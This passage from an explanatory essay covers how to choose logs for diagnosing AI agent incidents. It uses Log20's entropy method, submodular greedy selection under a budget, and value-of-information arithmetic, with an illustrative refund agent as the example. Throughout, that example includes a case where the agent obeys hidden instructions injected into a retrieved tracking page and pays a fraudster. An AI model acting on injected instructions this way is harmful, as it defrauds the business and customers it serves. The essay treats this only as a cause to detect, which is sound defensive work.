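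The results were much closer for real failures. Zhao and colleagues took 41 failures that HDFS users had reported and judged whether each log would have helped trace the cause. With the same limit on slowdown, Log20's entries would have helped in 28 cases and the developers' in 27. Zhao and colleagues made these judgments themselves and did not measure how long a diagnosis would take.

Entropy explains only part of Log20's help in the 28 cases. In 22 of them, helpful entries were on paths that never occurred in the sampled runs. Log20 has no probabilities for such paths, so it logs all the code that the sample never reached. Entries chosen by entropy, on rare paths within the sample, helped in 13 cases, but they were the only helpful entries in just 6 of those.

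A rare log entry can help by being absent. In one of the failures, a secondary HDFS server was slowly leaking memory because it never called a function that clears a cache after startup. Log20 had put an entry in that function because it seldom ran, and the missing entry pointed to the cause.

A near tie with the developers is still a good result for an automatic method, because the developers had experience with their system that the operator of a new agent lacks. In the revision histories of HDFS's parent project and two related systems, Zhao and colleagues found 21,642 changes made only to add logging statements. They considered these additions afterthoughts, often prompted by a failure.

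### Before and after Log20

An earlier tool, Errlog, adds a logging statement wherever a common kind of error can occur, such as a failed request to the operating system. *Be Conservative* (Yuan, Park and colleagues, 2012) reports that Errlog cut diagnosis time by 60.7% in a controlled study. It also examined 250 software failures and found that in 57% of them the program had not printed any error message. The problem seems smaller in newer software, since Zhao and colleagues cite 24% for four systems that include HDFS.

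Logging errors is a sensible minimum for an agent too, but many harmful runs contain no errors. If the refund agent obeys hidden instructions and pays a fraudster, every tool call may succeed. Log20 was an attempt to choose which non-error events to log.

Later research has mostly turned to language models. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on language models and logs published from 2020 to 2025. The methods for writing logging statements mostly learn from existing code. An early one, LANCE, used a model trained to add one logging statement to a function, even if the function needed none or several. Later methods determine how many statements to add, or give the model the surrounding functions and examples from the same project.

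Researchers usually score these methods by whether they put a log statement where a developer had put one. Ma and colleagues point out that several positions can be equally reasonable. Imitating developers also reproduces the gaps in their logging. For example, the default HDFS logs left 3.71 of the 6.41 bits of uncertainty unresolved.

*ReLog* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores logs by what a reader can do with them. It adds logging statements to a faulty program, runs the program, and has a language model judge whether the output explains the failure. If the output doesn't, ReLog revises the statements. In a test on 311 known defects, a model that read these logs along with the source code repaired 97. This measure is much closer to what an operator wants than a count of bits, but ReLog needs a failure it can reproduce, so an operator who has had no incidents could only give it staged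 failures.

### Tool calls as paths

The entropy method carries over to agents if a path is a sequence of tool calls. Suppose the refund agent's test runs follow four paths (illustrative figures):

| Path | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Order lookup, policy page, refund | 70% |
| Order lookup, policy page, refusal | 20% |
| Order lookup, policy page, parcel-tracking page, refund | 5% |
| Failed order lookup, second lookup, policy page, refund | 5% |

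The entropy is 1.26 bits. The shop can now work out what each candidate log would leave:

| What the shop logs | Average entries per run | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Refunds and failed tool calls | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Refunds and tracking pages | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Refunds, failed tool calls and tracking pages | 0.90 | 0 |
| Every tool call | 2.90 | 0 |

As in HDFS, recording only the rare events identifies the path just as well as recording everything, with less than a third of the entries. The comparison counts all entries equally, although a copy of a page takes up far more space than an error code.

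*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, June 2026) calculates similar measures from agent traces. Trajectory entropy is the entropy of whole paths, and tool entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls across tools. Arigbabu tested the measures on 72 synthetic runs of four agent designs. A design that always took the same two steps had a trajectory entropy of 0 bits, while one that could search and run code had 1.89 bits. Higher entropy did not mean better work, since the search-and-code design succeeded in 61% of runs and another design with slightly lower entropy succeeded in 78%.

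Arigbabu uses entropy to describe an agent's behavior and detect changes in it, such as when an agent that normally relies on one tool starts using several. The measures don't determine what to log, and they depend on what is already logged. In a second trial, Arigbabu built the same study-planning agent in two software frameworks and found identical trajectory and tool entropy, because both versions reported their work through the same trace format. A sparse log can make different runs look alike, so the shop has to calculate the starting entropy from test runs with every signal recorded.

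Unseen paths are a harder problem for agents than for HDFS. Log20 can list the code its sample never reached and log all of it. An agent's code doesn't show every path the agent might take, because the model may call the available tools in an order nobody has seen before.

### When every run is unique

Agents also produce text, which rarely repeats exactly. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. Depending on the model, ten runs of the same task used an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools. The inputs to the tools varied more, and the final replies matched word for word in less than 5% of comparisons. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so real runs would probably vary more.

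Sequences of tool names therefore repeat often enough to count, but full traces do not. If every run in a sample is unique, the entropy is the logarithm of the sample size, about 10 bits for 1,000 runs and 16.6 bits for 100,000, whatever the agent was doing. Any log with a unique item for each run would then leave no entropy. The shop could get a perfect score by storing only the time of each request to the millisecond, even though those times wouldn't explain what the agent did.

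Log20 had a milder version of this problem. The number of times a loop in HDFS repeats depends on the amount of data. Counting the repetitions gave 1,668 paths among the 2,350 requests, and even ten log entries per request removed little of the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues based their main results on whether a run reached each place at all, which reduced the number of paths to 250. They argued that developers reading a log usually check whether an entry appears, not how often.

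The shop would also have to decide which differences between runs to ignore. It could reasonably start by comparing tool names. In Yagubyan's experiment, tasks on which a model used tools in a consistent order had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Consistency in the tools' inputs had no clear relation to success, and much of the variation in inputs was harmless, such as different wording in a search.

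For refunds, however, some inputs matter a lot. A payment to a fraudster's account can follow the same sequence of tools as a payment to the customer. The shop could record whether the account matched the original purchase, and group the amounts into a few ranges. But choosing these groups requires deciding which differences are important, and entropy doesn't measure importance.

### Equal bits, unequal value

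Log20 missed a detail of this kind in one of the 41 failures. The developers' log included the size of a file block, which was critical for the diagnosis. Log20 put an entry on the same path but left out the size, because it records a value only if the program uses that value to decide which path to take. A refund amount could be missing from an agent's log for the same reason.

Adding failed tool calls to a log of refunds removes 0.27 bits of uncertainty about which of the four paths the refund agent took, and so does adding copies of tracking pages. But hidden instructions would appear in a copy of the tracking page, so the copies are worth $48,000 per incident for choosing a repair if they have the hit and false alarm rates assumed earlier. The record of failed calls is worth nothing for that choice if order lookups fail equally often whether the cause is an injection or a misread instruction.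 *The fitness value of information* describes the same problem in biology, where entropy does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant information.

Entropy also gives very little weight to rare events, however harmful they are. At one incident in 500,000 requests, the uncertainty about whether a given request is an incident is only about 0.00004 bits. A log that revealed every incident would remove only that much uncertainty per request, while a log of harmless lookup failures would remove thousands of times as much.

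The shop could avoid some of this by measuring only uncertainty about the cause of an incident, using the probabilities from its prior and its staged failures. That would exclude irrelevant differences between runs, but it would still leave out the stakes. Suppose injection has a prior probability of 0.2. The record that flags 90% of injections and 20% of misread instructions removes 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the cause and is worth $4,000 per incident. The record that flags 50% of injections and no misread instructions removes only slightly more, 0.27 bits, but is worth $20,000 per incident.

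The values differ so much because a flag from the first record raises the probability of injection only to 53%, while a flag from the second makes injection certain. A probability of 53% is barely enough to justify changing the repair, so the engineer will often be wrong after changing it.

For at least one decision, a log's value does equal the average number of bits of uncertainty it removes. Suppose an investigator gives a probability for each cause and loses −log₂ of the probability given to the true cause. The lowest expected loss is then the entropy. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, work out which measures of uncertainty can come from a decision problem. The shop's engineer isn't scored on stated probabilities, so there is no reason to expect bits to match the loss from choosing the wrong repair.

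According to Xu, the statistician Morris DeGroot had already generalized entropy to arbitrary losses. In this version, uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that someone can achieve with what they know. The reduction in uncertainty from reading a record is then its value of information. To calculate it, the shop needs the losses, which it could ignore when it was counting paths.

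## Choosing a set of signals under a budget

The shop can use DeGroot's measure to put a dollar value on any log, but it still has to decide which of the 32 possible combinations of its five signals to pay for. If it values the signals one at a time and buys the best ones, it may pay twice for the same information, because two signals can reveal the same cause.

### Five signals and $10,000

Suppose the refund agent's incidents have four possible causes. Identifying an injection is worth $10,000 a year to the shop, close to the $9,600 calculated earlier for page copies. Identifying wrong arguments, where the agent sends a tool the wrong order number or amount, is worth $8,000, changed settings $6,000, and excess permissions $4,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, each signal reveals a given cause either every time or never. These figures are illustrative.

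| Signal | Yearly cost | Causes it reveals | Value on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | $5,000 | Injection, wrong arguments | $18,000 |
| Written reasoning | $5,000 | Wrong arguments, changed settings | $14,000 |
| Copies of retrieved pages | $4,000 | Injection | $10,000 |
| Software version and settings | $1,000 | Changed settings | $6,000 |
| Permissions | $2,000 | Excess permissions | $4,000 |

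The last column adds up to $52,000, although identifying all four causes is worth only $28,000. Storing everything would cost $17,000, but the shop has $10,000 to spend.

If the shop ranks the signals by their individual value, it buys the tool records and the written reasoning. These use up the $10,000 budget and yield only $24,000, because both reveal wrong arguments and neither reveals excess permissions. Ranking by value per dollar gives the same yield for the same spending. The shop then buys the version and settings, the tool records and, because the reasoning no longer fits the budget, the page copies, but it pays twice to identify injections.

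The shop should look at marginal value instead, which is what a signal adds to the value of the signals already chosen. Greedy selection builds a set by repeatedly adding the item with the best marginal value, or the best marginal value per unit of cost. The table shows the marginal value per dollar before each choice:

| Signal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | **6.0** | Already chosen | Already chosen |
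| Tool inputs and outputs | 3.6 | **3.6** | Already chosen |
| Written reasoning | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Copies of retrieved pages | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Permissions | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

The shop ends up logging the version and settings, the tool records and the permissions. Together they cost $8,000 and reveal all four causes, which gives the full value of $28,000. The page copies were worth storing when the shop considered them alone, but adding them to this set would cost $4,000 and reveal no further causes.

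Greedy selection that ignores cost can reach the same log, but only if a tie is broken the right way. It picks the tool records first. The reasoning would then add $6,000, and so would the version and settings. If the shop picks the version and settings, which are cheaper, it has room for permissions and reaches $28,000. If it picks the reasoning, it has no budget left and stays at $24,000. The lecture notes *Optimization of submodular functions* point out that how ties are broken doesn't affect the analysis of the greedy method. That is true of the guarantee, but tie-breaking can still change the result, as it does here.

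This answer optimistically assumes that the tool records reveal every injection. They would reveal one that sent money to an account unconnected with the order, for example, but not one that changed only the amount. If they reveal a share *t* of injections, the chosen log is worth $18,000 + *t* × $10,000. The best log within the budget that includes page copies, such as the copies with the tool records and the version and settings, is worth $24,000. The page copies therefore belong in the log if *t* is below 60%. The shop can estimate *t* from staged failures, and the estimate needs to be only precise enough to show which side of 60% *t* is on. A rough estimate would be enough if it came out at 90% or 20%, while one near 60% would mean that the two logs were about equally good.

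### Diminishing returns

Each candidate signal has a cost *c*, and a function *F* gives the value of any log *A* made from these signals. The problem is to find the log with the highest *F(A)* whose total cost is at most the budget *B*.

The five signals give 32 possible sets to log, few enough for the shop to check by hand, and only 21 fit its budget. If the shop split the signals into 20 separate fields, it would have about a million sets to compare, and with 40 fields it would have about a trillion.

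Greedy selection avoids this search, and it comes with a guarantee if *F* has two properties. *F* must be monotone, which means that adding a signal never lowers the value. It must also be submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: a signal adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for any set *A* contained in a larger set *B*, and any signal *x* outside *B*:

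*F(A* + *x)* − *F(A)* ≥ *F(B* + *x)* − *F(B)*

The refund example has both properties. A signal's marginal value is the total worth of the causes it reveals that the rest of the log does not, and a larger log leaves fewer such causes. Written reasoning adds $14,000 of value to an empty log, $6,000 to a log of tool records, and nothing once the log also contains the version and settings.

Submodular functions are easy to combine. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, note that a weighted sum of submodular functions is also submodular as long as the weights are positive. If the value of a log has diminishing returns for choosing repairs and also for settling disputes, the shop can add the two and still use the greedy method. It can also average over several guesses about how common each cause is.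 (The property isn't automatic, since some signals are worth more together than apart.)

The entropy that Log20 uses to choose logging statements is submodular too. The path that a program takes determines what it logs, so someone who knew the path would have no uncertainty about the log. This gives a short derivation, where *H*(*a* | *b*) is the uncertainty about *a* that remains for someone who knows *b*:

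*H*(path) − *H*(path | log) = *H*(log) − *H*(log | path) = *H*(log)

The left side is the number of bits of uncertainty that the log removes. It equals the middle expression because two things always carry the same amount of information about each other. The last term of the middle expression is zero, so the number of bits removed is the entropy of the log itself. Adding a statement *s* to a log *A* removes a further *H*(*s* | *A*) bits, the uncertainty about *s* that remains after reading *A*. This number never increases as *A* grows, because reading more can't make a person less certain on average, a principle that Krause and Guestrin call "information never hurts".

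In the nine-path function, for example, logging each comparison removes 0.50 bits of uncertainty by itself but only 0.22 bits if the program already logs each new maximum. The derivation treats a log as an unordered collection of entries, as the method of Zhao and colleagues does. If the log preserved the order of entries, adding the comparisons would remove 1.28 bits instead of 0.22, and returns would no longer diminish.

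### Where the 63% comes from

The guarantee for signals of equal cost comes from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*. Suppose the shop can afford *k* signals. Write *OPT* for the value of the best possible set of *k*, and call the difference between *OPT* and the value of the current log the gap. The argument has four steps:

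1. If the shop added the whole of the best set to its current log, the value would be at least *OPT*, because extra signals never lower it.
2. Those *k* signals would therefore close the gap between them. By diminishing returns, their separate marginal values add up to at least the gap.
3. At least one of the *k* must have a marginal value of 1/*k* of the gap or more.
4. Greedy selection adds the signal with the highest marginal value, so it closes at least 1/*k* of the gap.

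Each choice leaves at most (1 − 1/*k*) of the previous gap. An empty log starts with a gap of *OPT*, so after *k* choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* × *OPT*. This limit is 25% of *OPT* for two signals, 30% for three and 33% for five. As *k* grows, it approaches 1/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718), or about 37%. Greedy selection therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best value.

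The greedy method can miss the best set because it never takes back a choice. Suppose one signal reveals causes 1 and 2, another reveals causes 3 and 4, and a third reveals causes 1, 3 and 5. Causes 1 to 4 are worth $5,000 each and cause 5 is worth $1,000. If the budget allows two signals, the greedy method picks the third signal first, because it is worth the most at $11,000. Either of the others then adds only $5,000, for a total of $16,000. The first two signals together are worth $20,000. The greedy method therefore gets 80% of the best possible value, and it is guaranteed to get at least 75% when choosing two signals.

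More computation can improve the guarantee. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) describe methods that start from every set of *q* signals and complete each one greedily. For a choice of five signals, the guarantee is 67% of the best value when *q* is 0, 75% when *q* is 1, and 82% when *q* is 2. Each increase of one in *q* multiplies the computation by roughly the number of candidate signals. They proved that no method with the same order of computation can have a better guarantee.

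Krause and Guestrin found a different kind of limit, which applies when observations are chosen by how many bits of uncertainty they remove. They started from the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick a fixed number of sets from an overlapping collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. They turned each element into a fair coin flip, and each set into an observation that reveals the results of its coins. Each flip has one bit of uncertainty, so the number of bits a group of observations removes equals the number of elements the corresponding sets cover.

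Any fast method that always achieved more than 63% of the best reduction in uncertainty would therefore do the same for maximum coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method can do this unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different.

These limits apply to the hardest possible cases, and an operator's own problem may well be easier. *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) improves on the 1978 guarantee when at least half of the candidates are chosen, such as three signals out of five if they all cost the same.

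### When signals differ in cost

The shop's signals differ in cost, from $1,000 to $5,000, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply directly. Greedy selection that ignores cost can do very badly when costs differ. Suppose the budget is $10,000. One signal costs $10,000 and is worth $10,000, while ten others cost $1,000 each, reveal different causes and are worth $9,000 each. Greedy selection spends the whole budget on the expensive signal, although the ten cheap ones would have been worth $90,000 together.

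Dividing by cost seems the obvious remedy, but it can fail just as badly. Leskovec and Faloutsos (2008), in *Tools for large graph mining*, give an example with two items, which looks like this in the shop's terms:

| Signal | Cost | Value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | $10 | $20 | 2.0 |
| Large | $10,000 | $15,000 | 1.5 |

The tiny signal has the better ratio, so the shop buys it first. It then has $9,990 left and can't afford the large one. It ends up with $20 of value instead of $15,000, and making the tiny signal smaller would make the result worse without limit. Maio, Alexanderian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* that this failure happens because the ratio doesn't show a sensor's total value.

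One remedy is to run the greedy method twice, once with plain marginal value and once with marginal value per dollar, and keep the better log. This guarantees at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best value. The proof extends the argument for equal costs. When signals are chosen by value per dollar, one that costs *c* closes at least *c*/*B* of the remaining gap, so by the time spending reaches the budget *B*, at most 1/*e* of the original gap is left. But the last signal may not fit in the budget. Together, that signal and the ones bought before it are worth at least 63% of the best value, so either the earlier signals or the last one must be worth at least half of that. If it's the last one, the run with plain marginal value does at least as well, because it starts with the most valuable single signal the shop can afford.

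Running both versions makes a difference for the refund agent if the tool records reveal no injections at all. Selecting by marginal value per dollar then gives a log of the version and settings, the page copies and the permissions. This log is worth $20,000 and leaves $3,000 of the budget that can't be usefully spent. Selecting by plain marginal value gives a log of the reasoning and the page copies, which is worth $24,000, the highest value of any log within the budget in this case.

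A stronger remedy restores the full 63%. The operator starts with each affordable set of three signals and keeps adding the signal with the highest marginal value per dollar that still fits the budget. The operator then compares the results with every smaller set and keeps the best. Other researchers developed this method for general submodular functions, and Krause and Guestrin applied it to choosing observations. With *n* candidates, the number of calculations grows as *n*⁵ instead of *n*². For 20 signals, that means roughly three million calculations instead of 400, which is easy for a computer if each one is a simple sum. For the 1,402 places that an average HDFS write request passes through, it would mean about five quadrillion.

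For the shop, starting from triples would mean checking every set within budget, because even its four cheapest signals exceed the budget, at $12,000 in total. Starting from triples would also have found the best set in the six-path example, which Log20's own method missed, because that set was a pair that fit the budget.

Both remedies also work for choosing how much detail to record. Maio and colleagues treat sensors that measure the same quantity, but differ in accuracy and price, as separate candidates. The shop could likewise list "page address", "page summary" and "full page copy" as three signals. The summary would add nothing to a log that already held the full copy, so a method based on marginal value would not select it after the copy.

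### Checking a log that someone has already chosen

A guarantee of 32% or 63% describes the worst case, without using the actual values of the signals. Once the operator has chosen a particular log, diminishing returns give a much more useful bound. The operator calculates how much value each omitted signal would add to that log, then finds the largest total of these marginal values that fits within the full budget. No log within the budget can be worth more than the current log plus that total.

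Suppose the shop had picked the tool records and the written reasoning by intuition, for a value of $24,000. Adding permissions to this log would add $4,000, while page copies or the version and settings would add nothing. The best log can therefore be worth no more than $28,000, so the intuitive choice has at least about 86% of the best value. None of the remaining signals would add value to the log that greedy selection found, so no log is worth more. The shop can reach both conclusions without comparing every possible log.

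Diminishing returns also make selection faster. A candidate's marginal value cannot rise as other signals are added to the log, so its value from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current value. The method keeps the candidates in order of their old values and recalculates only the top one. If that candidate still ranks first, no other can beat it, and the method adds it to the log. This shortcut, called lazy evaluation, gives the same result as recalculating every value.

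The saving could matter a lot to an operator who measures value by experiment. In the refund example, a table of causes determines the value of each log, but a real shop might have to stage failures, hide the signals outside the log, and see how often investigators find the cause. The experts who labeled the Who&When failures took just under half an hour for each. At half an hour per case, testing one log on 100 staged failures would take 50 hours, and testing all 20 affordable logs that contain at least one signal would take 1,000. Lazy selection by marginal value per dollar would test the five signals separately and then three combinations, which would take 400 hours. Language models would be faster than human investigators. Humans would also need fresh cases for each test, because they would remember the answers.

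Such measurements contain errors, but small errors have a limited effect. Krause and Guestrin show that if every marginal value is accurate to within ε, greedy selection of *L* equal-cost signals loses at most a further 2*L*ε. If the shop chose three signals and could measure each marginal value to within $500, the guarantee would fall by up to $3,000. But the earlier test with 50 injections and 50 misread instructions had a margin of error of about $15,000 per incident, or $3,000 a year at one incident every five years. Errors that large would lower the guarantee by up to $18,000, making it almost useless here. Preferring a signal with a clearly higher marginal value would still be sensible.

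The guarantee applies to a log's value before subtracting its cost. If the best log is worth $28,000 and costs $10,000, the shop gains $18,000 from it. A log with the same cost but only 63% of the value would be worth about $17,700, for a gain of $7,700, or 43% of the best gain. An operator who can choose the budget should also compare the value each step adds with its cost. The refund shop gets $6 of value per dollar from the version and settings, $3.60 from the tool records, $2 from permissions and nothing from any further signal, so it has no reason to spend the remaining $2,000.

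### Tests on sensors, water pipes and blogs

The best evidence on how these methods perform comes from research on where to put sensors. Krause and Guestrin built a model from five days of temperature readings, taken every 30 seconds in a research lab. They used the model to choose a few of the lab's sensors, then tested how well those sensors predicted the average temperatures of larger areas over the next two days.

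They compared two greedy rules. The first, which was common practice, picks the sensor whose reading is hardest to predict from the sensors already chosen. The second picks the sensor that most reduces uncertainty about the temperatures of interest. Five sensors chosen by the second rule gave more accurate predictions than any number up to 20 chosen by the first. The first rule tended to choose sensors at the edges of the lab, because a sensor's reading is hard to predict from sensors far away. Part of the range of a sensor at the edge is wasted on space outside the lab.

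In a second test, they chose among 77 traffic detectors on highways in the San Francisco Bay Area and predicted the lowest speed in each region. The second rule was again clearly better. Sets chosen by the first rule removed slightly less uncertainty about the regions than sets picked at random.

In an agent's log, the first rule would favor request times recorded to the millisecond, which are unique but don't help identify the cause. The second rule subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the investigator knew the cause. Nearly all of a timestamp's unpredictability would remain, so its score drops to about zero.

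Diminishing returns hold for the second rule if the sensors' errors are independent once the true temperatures are known. Krause and Guestrin also tried a model that linked neighboring sensors, which violates this condition. The rule still worked, and the prediction error fell below 20%, which it had not done with the simpler model. This result is encouraging for agent logs, where one software fault may affect several signals at once, but it is a single case.

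Leskovec and Faloutsos describe two much larger tests of CELF, a method Leskovec, Krause, Guestrin and others had published the year before. CELF runs both versions of greedy selection with lazy evaluation and keeps the better result. One test placed sensors in a city's water network of 21,000 nodes and 25,000 pipes. The researchers simulated 3.6 million contaminations, which took 50 computers a month, and recorded when each contamination would reach each point. In each contamination, a sensor protects the people the contaminated water would have reached after the alarm. Two sensors together protect everyone whom either would have protected alone, so their benefits overlap as the shop's signals do.

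The other test was to choose which blogs to read in order to catch spreading stories early. The data covered 45,000 blogs over a year and included 10 million posts and 350,000 cascades, which are chains of posts that linked to one another.

| | Blogs | Water network |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with ordinary greedy selection | 700 times as fast | About 10 times as fast |
| Compared with simple rules of thumb | Much better | Much better |
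| Bound calculated from the result | At most 13% below the best | Much tighter than the general bound |

Under the general bound for equal costs, the chosen blogs could have been up to 37% worse than the best set. Checking the actual result cut that maximum shortfall by about two-thirds. The true shortfall may have been smaller still, but it is unknown because nobody could calculate the best set.

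These tests provide strong evidence that greedy selection finds a nearly optimal set for the operator's chosen goal, but they don't test whether that goal is the right one. In the water network, minimizing the number of people affected led to different sensor locations than maximizing the number of contaminations detected. Similarly, an operator may need different logs for raising alarms than for making repairs.

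In the blog test, CELF chose large, popular blogs when the budget limited the number of blogs. When the budget limited the total number of posts instead, it chose many small blogs that each took part in only a few cascades. The researchers got good results with a compromise between the two limits that required reading few blogs and few posts. When they tested the choices on later stories that the method had not seen, limiting the selection to bigger blogs improved the results, probably because a small blog that happened to catch a few stories one year may catch none the next.

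The shop's chosen log has a similar weakness. Permissions and the version and settings are cheap, but each was chosen because it reveals exactly one cause on the shop's list, so they may be little help with a cause that isn't on it. The shop can allow for this by adding "other causes" as a fifth row, with its own value and an estimate of how much of it each signal would reveal. Suppose that row is worth $6,000 and only the written reasoning reveals it. A log of the tool records and the reasoning would then be worth $30,000 and cost $10,000, while the log that greedy selection chose would still be worth $28,000 and cost $8,000. Switching to the log with the reasoning would add $2,000 of value and $2,000 of cost, so the choice would depend on a guess about causes nobody has thought of.

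## When signals are worth more together than apart

The guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best value depends on diminishing returns. The refund example had them, but real logs may not. Some records are worth little unless the shop can read them alongside another record, so a method that adds one signal at a time can miss both.

### Records that are useless on their own

Krause and Guestrin give a simple example in which two fair coins are flipped and we want to know whether they landed differently (the "exclusive or" of the two results). Seeing one coin leaves the chance that they differ at 50%, so it removes 0 bits of uncertainty, while seeing both removes the full 1 bit. Each coin has zero marginal value on its own, so greedy selection would have no basis for picking either.

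An agent can fail in the same way. Suppose half of the parcel-tracking pages that the refund agent reads put the day first in dates and half put the month first. The agent is set to expect one format in half of its runs and the other format in the rest, regardless of the page. (All figures for the shop are again illustrative.) It misreads the delivery date whenever the setting doesn't match the page. An engineer would need both a copy of the page and a record of the setting to see the mismatch.

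Missing identifiers are probably a more common problem. Suppose the shop logs what the agent reads, and its payment gateway keeps a separate log with its own reference numbers. The first log shows that one run read a page with hidden instructions. The second shows that $900 went to an unknown account. If 16 runs are equally likely to have made that payment, the engineer has 4 bits of uncertainty about which one did. A run identifier stored in both logs would remove all 4 bits. The identifier takes up only a few bytes and is worth nothing without the logs, but the engineer needs it to connect the payment to the page.

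The shop could also match most payments to runs by timestamp, since it gets a request every five minutes on average. This would be harder in busy hours, and it would fail if the gateway sent payments in nightly batches. An operator with a hundred runs a second could hardly use this method.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals like these complements, and call signals with diminishing returns substitutes. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, because each is worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each alone is only somewhat related to rain, but rain is much more likely when the two are close together.

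Agent logs show signs of complements too. In the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, adding the task description, agent settings and system design improved accuracy at naming the faulty component by 9 percentage points when the investigator also had the inputs to each step, but by only 2 points otherwise. The sample is small, so chance could explain part of the difference, but settings are plausibly more useful to someone who can see what the agent was responding to.

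A record can also be valuable because it shows when another record is unreliable. The record that flags 90% of injections and 20% of misread instructions is worth $48,000 per incident. Suppose the tracking site has an outage in 20% of incidents, whatever their cause, and that the record flags every incident during an outage but makes no false flags otherwise. A list of outages would be worth nothing alone, because outages are unrelated to the cause of the incident. But an engineer with the list could ignore flags raised during an outage and trust all the others. Together, the two records would be worth $56,000 per incident, so the list adds $8,000.

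### When returns do diminish

Krause and Guestrin prove that the number of bits a log removes has diminishing returns if its signals are independent given the cause. This means that for someone who already knows the cause, seeing one record gives no further hint about what the others show. The proof is short. The uncertainty about the cause that a log removes is

*H*(log) − *H*(log | cause)

Under the condition, the second term is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each signal. Adding a signal *s* to a log *A* therefore removes a further *H*(*s* | *A*) − *H*(*s* | cause) bits. As the log grows, *H*(*s* | *A*) never rises, and *H*(*s* | cause) doesn't change.

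The coins violate the condition, because someone who knows that they landed differently and sees heads on one knows that the other shows tails. The outage list violates it too, because a flag on a misread instruction can only mean that there was an outage.

Research on sensors has found similar limits. Maio and colleagues note that expected information gain is not submodular in general, but is for linear models with normally distributed quantities and uncorrelated measurement errors. *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (Crowley and Esnaola, 2024) proves this for networks in which each sensor has its own independent noise.

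When the condition fails in an agent's log, the usual reason is a shared influence other than the cause, such as an outage or a fault in the logging software. Such an influence doesn't always make the signals complements. If two detectors give false alarms on the same pages, the second adds less than it would if its errors were independent. The shop can look for such links in its staged failures by checking, separately for each cause, whether two signals fire together more or less often than expected by chance. With 50 cases per cause, it would notice only strong links.

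### Two weak signals

Even when signals are independent given the cause, their dollar value may not have diminishing returns. Suppose the shop has a signal that fires in 60% of injections and 45% of misread instructions. A flag raises the probability of injection only from the usual prior of 40% to 47%, so it never changes the repair, and the signal alone is worth $0.

Suppose a second signal has the same rates and is independent of the first given the cause. Both fire together in 36% of injections and 20.25% of misread instructions. When they do, the probability of injection is 54%, and the engineer should repair the page handling. Doing so saves 0.36 × $80,000 = $28,800 and costs 0.2025 × $120,000 = $24,300, so the pair is worth $4,500 per incident.

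| Weak signals in the log | Value per incident | Added by the last signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 3 | $6,345 | $1,845 |
| 4 | $9,038 | $2,693 |

The fourth signal adds more value than the third because it makes a new rule worthwhile. With three signals, the engineer should change the repair only if all of them fire, but with four, the engineer should change it if at least three fire.

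Measured in bits, the returns diminish as the theorem requires. The first signal removes 0.0157 bits of uncertainty about the cause, and the second removes 0.0153. The signals' value for choosing a repair behaves differently because beliefs can shift gradually, while the engineer has only two repairs to choose from. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) makes the same point about decisions in general, noting that it may take several observations to change an action.

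The same two signals can be substitutes for a shop with different beliefs. If injections and misread instructions were equally likely, the first signal would be worth $15,000 per incident and the second would add only $750. Chen and Waggoner largely rule out signals that are substitutes for every decision, apart from trivial cases. A shop therefore has to recheck whether two records are complements or substitutes when its priors or available repairs change.

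### Why a little information may be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described a more general version of this problem in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates their theorem, which concerns a signal whose informativeness can increase gradually from zero. If the chances of each signal result change smoothly as informativeness increases, and the best action also changes smoothly from a single starting point, the marginal value of information is zero at the start. If a more informative signal is worth anything, the marginal value must therefore rise somewhere along the way.

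This is because a small turn could help in only two ways, and neither works at the start. It changes how often each result appears, which has no effect while the decision maker takes the same action after every result. It also lets the decision maker adjust the action slightly, but the original action was already the best one, so a slight adjustment gains almost nothing.

The effect is easier to see when there are only a few possible actions, as in the shop. Suppose a detector fires in (50 + *d*)% of injections and (50 − *d*)% of misread instructions. It is worth nothing until *d* reaches 10. Each point above 10 adds $2,000 per incident, up to $80,000 for a perfect detector. A shop that tried a cheap, poor detector first and found it useless might wrongly conclude that a better one wasn't worth buying. Chade and Schlee list a similar consequence for markets, that buyers do not buy small quantities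 of information.

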